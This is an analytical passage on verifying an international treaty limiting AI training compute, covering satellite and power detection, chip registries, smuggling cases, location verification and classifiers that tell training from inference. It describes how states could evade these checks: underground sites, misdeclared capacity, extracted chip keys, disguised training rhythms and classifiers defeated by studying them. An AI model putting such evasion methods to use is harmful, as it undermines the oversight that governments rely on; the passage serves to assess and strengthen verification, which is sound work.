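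Infrared images might help, because an operator can disguise a building more easily than its heat. Wasil and colleagues call them particularly promising for concealed sites. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, which went into orbit in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. According to the Federation's study, data halls, chillers and substations should be visible at that resolution, though the study leaves testing this to future research. A heat signal could also come from a foundry or chemical plant. A state that wants to hide its data centre's heat could build underground or pump the heat into a lake or the sea.

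### How large a run has to be before it shows

The first Colossus data centre held 200,000 chips and had a published capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip including cooling. This figure, together with the compute formula and the assumptions used earlier, gives the power that runs of different sizes need to finish in 100 days.

| Size of run | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in the draft treaty) | 290 | 0.43 MW |
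| 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 15 MW |
| 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 67,000 | 100 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 217 MW |

The largest of these runs is conspicuous because it needs a large substation, long rows of cooling units, and more than a quarter of the electricity that the city of San Diego uses on average. But Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 MW publicly announced since early 2021, so an observer who found another would still have to work out what it was for.

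A run at the draft treaty's limit needs only as much power as about 430 American homes. Its 36 servers would fit into one room of an office block, a university or a factory, and many such buildings already have the kind of cooling equipment they would need. Satellite images would therefore give an analyst no reason to examine the building more closely.

Outside observation is unreliable across a wide range between these extremes. The Federation's study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the usual features. Epoch AI's list includes American sites with roughly 100 MW of IT power or more. A 100 MW site could reach about 230 times the draft treaty's limit in 100 days and still be near the bottom of that list.

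A violator could make a run harder to see by training more slowly. Spread over a year, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 40,000 H100s and 59 MW. More efficient chips also reduce the power needed. At Abilene's ratio of power to compute, the 100-day version would need 117 MW of IT power. At Horinger's ratio it would need 304 MW, which is more than the whole Horinger site has. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. At those rates, the power needed for a given amount of compute falls by about 30% a year. A run of any fixed size is therefore becoming easier to hide, even though the biggest sites are becoming easier to see.

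A violator could also use a known site. Suppose a state declares 100 MW at a data centre that has 130 MW. The difference is well within the error of an estimate from cooling equipment, yet the extra 30 MW supports 20,000 H100s, enough to pass the draft treaty's limit in about a day and a half.

### Electricity, customs records and money

Electricity data measure consumption more directly than an image of fans. An outsider could obtain them by spying on the grid operator or, with more difficulty, by placing sensors on the grid. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the energy that reaches a data centre into an approximate number of FLOP, but expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. The conversion depends on the type of chip and how well the operator uses it. Power per unit of compute varies more than twofold among the sites in the table. According to Epoch AI, these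 sites typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a meter reading gives a narrower estimate of consumption than an image does, but it doesn't separate computing from cooling or training from inference.

A large unexplained electrical load could be an aluminium smelter or a cryptocurrency mine rather than a data centre. A state can also hide a data centre's consumption from the public grid by putting it next to a power plant. Wasil and colleagues offer a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's electricity use with its official growth figures and suspected exaggeration where the two diverged. That method detects a discrepancy in a national total, but a verifier has to find an individual data centre.

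Customs records show hardware crossing borders. A surge in chip imports beyond what a country's declared data centres could use would be suspicious. But customs categories are too broad to isolate AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from a company that publishes trade data, has to use a code for all processors and controllers as a proxy. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023. At about $25,000 a chip, 290 H100s cost some $7 million, or 0.002% of that trade. Chips that a country makes for itself never pass through customs.

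The record on deliberate evasion is poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, though many of these allegations have not been proven in court. The total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which the analysts put between 10% and 80%. They based that range on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud because they had nothing better.

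Import figures also leave out the chips that a country's companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are outside China. That range spans three million H100-equivalents, about ten thousand times the number needed for a training run at the draft treaty's limit. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need, came to nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, and the author would be surprised if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

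Financial intelligence would similarly rely on banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, which investigators would compare with customs data. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about $3.6 billion worth of H100s, a purchase that few organisations could make unobserved. But size does not guarantee quick discovery. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through an intermediary, and believe most of them went on to China. A much smaller order, such as $7 million placed through a shell company, would look like ordinary business.

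### Informants and intercepted messages

An insider can reveal a project's purpose, its size and who ordered it, which images cannot show. Wasil and colleagues include employees, contractors and local residents among potential whistleblowers, and recommend rewards, legal protection and secure channels. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle.

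This example may not carry over well. Those informants lived under a government that wanted to hear from them, whereas someone who exposes a covert state programme may face prison or worse. A small project also has few people who could talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, which would make it harder to cut staff off from a verifier, but interviews require access that national technical means are meant to work without.

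Human sources have a mixed record of exposing secret facilities and weapons. In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly revealed a secret enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. That same year, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, relying in part on an informant who had made up claims about mobile weapons laboratories. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of either. An informant can therefore cause a far more serious false alarm than a misread cooling tower would.

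The five methods do not include signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. It could in principle reveal that a run is under way and who controls it. Governments seldom publish their successes, and they can't count the programmes they missed, so the public record gives no usable rate of detection. Outsiders therefore have the least basis for assessing the reliability of the sources best able to identify a small covert run.

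### A visible site and an invisible run

Even an exact count of a site's chips gives only an upper limit on the compute available for training runs there. For Colossus 2, that limit is about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days, under the assumptions used earlier.

To estimate the compute used in a particular run, an outsider needs either the factors in the compute formula or the size of the model and the amount of training data, which usually come from the developer. Outsiders estimate that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The 200,000 chips at the first Colossus site could have performed up to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is consistent with that estimate but would be equally consistent with a run a hundredth as large. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference,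 but a company's total doesn't give the size of any single run.

Identifying who uses a site can be as hard as identifying what they use it for. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus data centre and its competitor Anthropic as the user. Analysts learned that Anthropic uses Colossus 2 from an announcement, not from anything visible in Memphis. In October 2026 they changed the listed chip owner at a data centre in Ulanqab, China, from the operator VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)".

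### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available system on problems that require long reasoning. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors began to doubt that advanced AI would need as many chips as they had expected. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

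This was arguably an intelligence failure. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, partly to hold back Chinese AI, and needed to know how well the restrictions were working. A Chinese company still came close to the frontier, which evidently surprised investors and policymakers.

The case against is stronger, because DeepSeek had already disclosed its progress publicly. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published a technical report on V3, the base model for R1, and reported that the final training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first export controls, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 of them before Washington extended the controls to it in October 2023. The information was therefore available a month before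 the market reacted, and the failure was mostly in interpreting it. The shock to investors is also little evidence of what intelligence agencies had told their governments, which remains secret.

Some doubt about DeepSeek's numbers was reasonable because the published figure covers only the final run, not the research and experiments that preceded it, and outsiders could not check it. They still had to rely on fragmentary evidence in 2026, when a leaked transcript contained unusually specific remarks by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about its computing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared his claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and industry reports to judge which were plausible.

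The episode is discouraging for outside observation, even if nobody failed. The reported chip-hours correspond to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit in the draft treaty. The 2,048 chips would have taken about 57 days and drawn about 3 MW, far below the size at which satellite analysts begin to list a site. Foreign observers learned the run's size because DeepSeek chose to publish it.

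## Counting chips and knowing where they are

The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 were too few for a satellite to pick out, but they all had to be made, sold and shipped. A verifier who tracked chips from the factory might find a run of that size without having to search for the building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. They expect developers to get better at combining many sites into one training run, and they consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor. They propose that verifiers establish where every AI chip is on a starting date and then monitor each one.

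### From the factory to the shredder

Tracking would begin at the plants that make the chips. A chip factory prints dozens of copies of a large AI processor on a disc of silicon and discards the faulty ones. A packaging plant then joins each working processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. An inspector can check both plants' records against those of the memory suppliers. An H100 carries five memory stacks, so a company that declares 100,000 H100s needed 500,000 stacks. If its suppliers delivered 520,000, the extra 20,000 may have been spoiled in production or may be inside 4,000 undeclared chips. The inspector has to judge how much spoilage is believable, as nuclear inspectors do with material unaccounted for.

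These checks are feasible because so few companies are involved. Besides TSMC, the main ones are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Outsiders can already do a rough version of these checks. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests working out how much memory, packaging and silicon its chip counts would require, then comparing those amounts with industry estimates of supply.

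Otherwise accurate production records can name the wrong customer. In 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found that TSMC had made part of it, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Chip factories and packaging plants now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved or authorised the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

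Each finished chip has a serial number, and recent models also hold a secret cryptographic key that can be used to verify their identity. A registry would link the serial number to an owner and an address. If the buyer and seller both have to report a sale and only one does, the registrar has a discrepancy to investigate.

Inspectors would then visit the sites and look for a random sample of the chips on the list. If 1.5% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 200 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to check about 10,000 chips to have the same chance of noticing that 290 are missing from a site with a million. Sampling from the list also can't reveal chips that were never listed. After the count, seals on the racks and cameras at the exits would show whether anyone removed a chip between visits.

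A registry also has to cover the end of a chip's life, since an owner could report a working chip as scrap and move it elsewhere. If owners retired 5% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents each year and inspectors didn't check their reports, falsely reporting 30% of the retired chips as scrap would hide 300,000 a year. The registry should therefore list a chip until an inspector has matched its serial number and watched it being shredded.

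China's own production weakens this arrangement because TSMC's records and US licences don't cover Chinese factories. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Huawei's share at 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the total. A covert programme with that many H100-equivalents could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits Huawei's output at present, but Chinese memory makers are working to end it.

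Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to monitoring. But Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) argues that the controls also push China towards self-sufficiency. China would then make more of its chips in factories that no foreigner inspects, so an agreement with China would need inspectors in those factories too.

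### Chips sold before tracking began

Taking the starting inventory is the hardest step. Factory records can cover every new chip, but millions of chips were sold before anyone planned to track them, and some have since changed hands. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were operating, assuming a chip takes three months to go into service. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, so a count of working data centres would miss them.

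Suppose inspectors account for 98.5% of the 20 million:

missing chips = 20,000,000 × 0.015 = 300,000

At the earlier figure of 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100 in 100 days, the missing chips could together perform

300,000 × 3.5 × 10²¹ ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP,

which is about twice the estimate for Grok 4 and a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. The result could be higher still. Epoch AI gives the H100 a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a less precise 8-bit number format, and a developer who trained in that format at 40% of that peak would get about 2 × 10²⁷.

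A covert programme could reach these totals only if it had all the missing chips in working order, with servers and fast links between them. At the first Colossus site's ratio of power to chips, it would need 450 MW. The world's largest AI data centre in June 2025 held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so a single site with all the missing chips would be hard to overlook. Many of the chips would be broken, scattered among small owners or missing only because of clerical mistakes. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what a violator could be hiding, but inspectors would have no evidence that the true amount was lower.

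The stock has grown a lot since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the whole stock grows at that rate through 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Voronoi's figures imply sales of 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. If sales grow from there at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 2.5-fold a year, adding four quarters of them to the end-2025 stock gives nearly the same total. The table shows what different gaps in the inventory would mean.

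| Stock (H100-equivalents) | Share missing | Number missing | Possible FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 1.5% | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 52 million (end of 2026, extrapolated) | 1.5% | 780,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 52 million | 0.1% | 52,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 52 million | 0.0006% | 290 | 10²⁴ |

Concentrated ownership makes the inventory easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their accounts would be a good place to start. The other 29% is 5.8 million H100-equivalents spread across smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and resellers. Even if the five largest companies accounted for every chip, inspectors would still have to find 95% of this remainder to keep unaccounted-for capacity to 1.5% of the total.

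Outside estimates of the stock are much too rough to reveal such a gap. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales database extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central figure, and the database does not explicitly account for retired chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 its analysts also found they had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from another category in their ownership data, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The chipmakers' own records of each chip sold should be far better. But Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so its records may not name the final owner.

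If tracking had begun in January 2026, older chips would have fallen to about 38% of the stock by the end of the year, on the same extrapolation. Old missing chips would therefore matter less every year for an agreement that restricts only the largest runs. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, they would remain a problem for as long as they worked, because a few hundred are enough to exceed it.

### Locating a chip by timed signals

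Inspectors must be in the room to read a chip's serial number, but location verification would let them check where the chip is from a distance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method, citing Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with its secret key to prove its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

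maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is therefore no more than 1,500 km away. Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, and a reply within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers in different places, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

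Delays on real connections make the circles larger. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Each millisecond of unexplained delay can add as much as 150 km of uncertainty. Engineers have used the same principle for about two decades to locate ordinary computers on the internet, typically with errors of tens of kilometres where servers are dense and hundreds where they are sparse. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100s. This is encouraging evidence that the chips can answer, but a demonstration with a willing owner can't show how the method would work against a government trying to cheat.

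This accuracy may be enough for enforcing export controls, which mainly requires knowing whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. A compute agreement between the United States and China would require greater accuracy, because Chinese chips may legally be in China. The verifier would need to know whether a chip is at the declared data centre or in an undeclared building 30 km away, and could not distinguish the two with an error of 100 km.

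A state could also extract the secret key from a chip and put it in a small device at the declared address, which would respond in the chip's place while the chip ran somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, and MIRI's *Summary* of their study warns that present chips could not withstand a well-resourced attacker. A chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off, in storage or in a covert programme. Even a genuine response does not show what the chip is computing or who is renting it.

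Nvidia already has software that does some of this. NVIDIA (2026) introduced Fleet Intelligence in May as a tool for monitoring and optimising large numbers of chips. An agent on the customer's servers collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company developed a way to estimate location from such data and from network delays. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

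On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States and promised physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were equivalent to two and a half H100s, they would make up little more than 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that only Nvidia's two newest chip generations can use the software's cryptographic proof of identity, which excludes the H100. It also reports that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during audits or when the requirement will apply.

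| | Physical inspection | Timed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Almost immediate, once states grant access | Demonstrated on H100s; keys still need better protection |
| Cost | Rises with the number of sites and visits | Mostly development and installation; each later check is cheap |
| Intrusion | Inspectors and cameras inside data centres | Can reveal only a general location, but owners must accept a reporting mechanism |
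| Precision | The individual server | A region or country |
| Main way to cheat | Keep chips at a site nobody declared | Extract the key, or claim that the chip is broken |

Inspection is the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon, and it requires little labour. A site with 300,000 chips has 37,500 servers at eight chips each. If checking each server takes a minute, a team of eight can count them all in two working weeks. Timed signals would be more useful between visits and for chips scattered over many small sites, which would take inspectors a long time to visit.

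### Evidence from smuggling

US export controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of chip tracking. Smugglers usually buy chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country where the import is legal, relabel them and send them on to China. According to Reason, Reuters found in 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. Such a tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but only if someone suspects the shipment beforehand.

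Estimates of total smuggling are high and very uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, about 3% of the world's stock. The worked example assumes that half that share, 1.5%, is missing, which is not especially pessimistic.

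Epoch AI's analysts estimated total diversion in two ways. They first added up known cases and adjusted for undiscovered ones, which gave about 530,000. They then multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The estimates are close, but their ranges are so wide that they would have overlapped even if one estimate had been several times the other.

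The first result depends heavily on the correction for undiscovered cases. If investigators have found 100,000 diverted chips, the true total is a million if they detect 10% of the trade, but 125,000 if they detect 80%. They can't calculate the detection rate from the discovered cases alone, because they don't know how many they missed. Epoch AI settled on a central value of about 25%, but a footnote to its report gives the upper limit as 60% instead of 80%, which shows how little anyone knows about the rate.

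About 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases come from two sets of allegations, one against employees of Supermicro and the other against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Small schemes are sometimes discovered too, including one involving 400 older A100 chips, or 126 H100-equivalents. But a few such discoveries don't show that investigators would usually notice a diversion of 290 chips.

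The strength of the evidence also varies. The Supermicro case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The evidence is stronger in a case involving 1,776 H100s, because a plea deal supports the belief that those chips arrived.

Trade statistics can provide evidence of chip smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips, although customs offices can also classify the same goods differently. Comparing trade records can reveal a flow between two countries, but it does not identify the buyers, and it would fail if smugglers falsified the records in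 both countries.

Megaspeed is the closest parallel to a treaty inspection. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Some may have been in storage or on the way to a site, and Epoch AI's estimate allows that none went to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of its chips in Megaspeed's deployments, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Comparing imports with an on-site count revealed a large discrepancy, but a year later there was still no agreed explanation for it.

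The official response was slow. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities opened an investigation in 2024, that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* summarises an Axios report that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted. Lutnick's department denied part of the account. Pressure grew in November after news of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

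The United States cracked down within days. The export rule of 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. It also curbs rented computing. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

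Chris McGuire, a former US export control official, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would have almost no effect because the listing lacked a designation that extends such restrictions to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed, because other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made and officials will now deny Megaspeed's licence applications by default.

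For a compute agreement, the delay is at least as worrying as the uncertain detection rate. A state with only 290 H100s could have completed seven consecutive training runs at the draft treaty's limit between the opening of the investigation and the blacklisting. The obstacles in the last months were political, so better tracking would not have removed them.

### Chip security legislation

The main US proposal to require chip tracking is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, shortly after the Supermicro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that this version would not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown and would accept some existing security practices instead. But the House committee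 on China, which supports the bill, said it would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The latest version of the Act seems to allow both readings. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December 2026). By then, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, along with a bill on chip exports and another on chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines from export violations they report,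 but the House had yet to vote on it, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia says that it does not install secret trackers, and it designed Fleet Intelligence without the ability to switch chips off, a feature that would have raised fears of a back door. The feasibility objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires foreign customers to run software that can report where their chips are, but it still applies to a state willing to take chips apart to extract their keys.

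Even if the Act passes, it will cover only chips that leave the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the country, and a Chinese verifier would want a count of those chips too.

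## Telling training from other computing in a declared data centre

Even a complete count of the chips in both countries would not show what they were doing. To verify a pause, inspectors would have to tell training from inference at the declared sites, preferably without reading the operator's code or seeing its data. Researchers call this workload classification, and in 2026 several tested how well it works when the operator tries to mislead the inspector.

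### The traces that computing leaves

Each step of a training run has a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that traces the error to individual weights, and an update of the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it. In a large run, the chips must combine their results before each update, and all wait for the slowest. Their power draw rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second.

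Inference runs only the forward pass and doesn't update the weights. The chip first processes the prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and then generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast it can fetch the weights from memory. In a busy service, requests of different lengths are always starting and finishing, so the power draw fluctuates irregularly.

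Training also needs more memory than inference. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which fits on two H100s. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight because it stores several other quantities for each one, which brings the total to 1.1 TB, or at least 14 H100s. Training chips also have to send one another corrections for all 70 billion weights. Inference on a large model needs fast links too, but only within the small group of chips that share one copy of it, and the data leaving that group is mostly text.

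| Measurement | What an inspector could learn | What would stay secret | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the site's main supply | Whether one large, synchronised job dominates the site | Code, data and weights, and probably the model's design | The meter, and that no chips draw power from elsewhere |
| Current in one chip's supply cable | Whether that chip is training, within seconds | Code and data, though a fast probe might expose the model's design | The probe |
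| Counters built into the chip | How busy and hot the chip is, and how full its memory is | The contents of the memory | The chip and the software that reads it |
| Network traffic | Which chips work together and how much they exchange | The contents, if the inspector measures only volumes | The network device, and any computer that analyses copies |

### Power at the main supply

A single meter on a data centre's power supply might be enough to detect the rhythm of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm. Because the rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested, the program uses a method from sonar for tracking a tone as its pitch changes. Given five minutes of readings, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of cases without one.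 It needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

All these readings came from a computer model, because data-centre operators keep such measurements private. The model's training component is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference component themselves and have not checked it against real data. In the standard simulation, the training run accounted for 90% of the site's peak computing power, and in no simulation did it account for less than a fifth. A run on 290 chips would use about 3% of the chips at a site with 10,000.

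An operator can disguise training by changing its timing or mixing it with other work, though this usually makes the training slower or less effective. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight disguises, and seven of them hid at most a quarter of the five-minute recordings. The most effective hid up to 73%. When the program combined a whole day's recordings, it still caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. But 25 of the 200 simulated runs would probably have escaped however long the inspector watched. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, a 100-day run would take 193 days on the same chips, and a determined state might well accept that delay.

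The program detects a rhythm that work other than training can also produce. Large batches of routine inference may have a regular cycle, and the power management of some chips does too. The program will also detect any small training runs the agreement allows, and it cannot measure how large a run is.

Total energy use doesn't settle the size either. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format and the data, so the same electricity can pay for a few expensive operations or many cheap ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100, they got 1.16 in the worst case. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 under the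 tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work. If that share also held for 10,000 H100s, the work that could remain hidden over 100 days would be

0.059 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or five times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

### Measurements on single chips

An inspector who can get closer to the hardware can learn much more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models in training and inference, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the weight update,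 when the current signal is quieter than in the rest of the training step.

The probe took ten million samples a second. That could worry an operator, because attackers have recovered a model's design and even its weights from physical signals in earlier work that Gargiulo and Kulp cite. However, accuracy barely fell when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. An agreement could therefore require a slower probe, which would probably reveal less about the model.

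Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the training in three of the tests. In the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule after seeing that disguise, and a state would not give inspectors samples of its own disguises.

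The accuracy may not carry over to new recordings either. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new data from the same type of chip. The classifier trained on recordings of disguised training detected all three hidden runs in one test, but labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The classifier trained only on undisguised work mislabelled 2.4% of the prompt reading, but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

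Nvidia's chips also contain counters that report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, about half of them disguised. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on data from eight types of chip, it correctly classified undisguised work on the ninth more than 99% of the time.

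They also acted as both evader and inspector over five rounds, inventing disguises and then improving the classifier. On average, the classifier was right 95% of the time on disguises it had not seen, excluding those designed with knowledge of how it worked. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. A state would probably try to obtain the inspectors' classifier, so the last round best indicates how well the method would work against a state.

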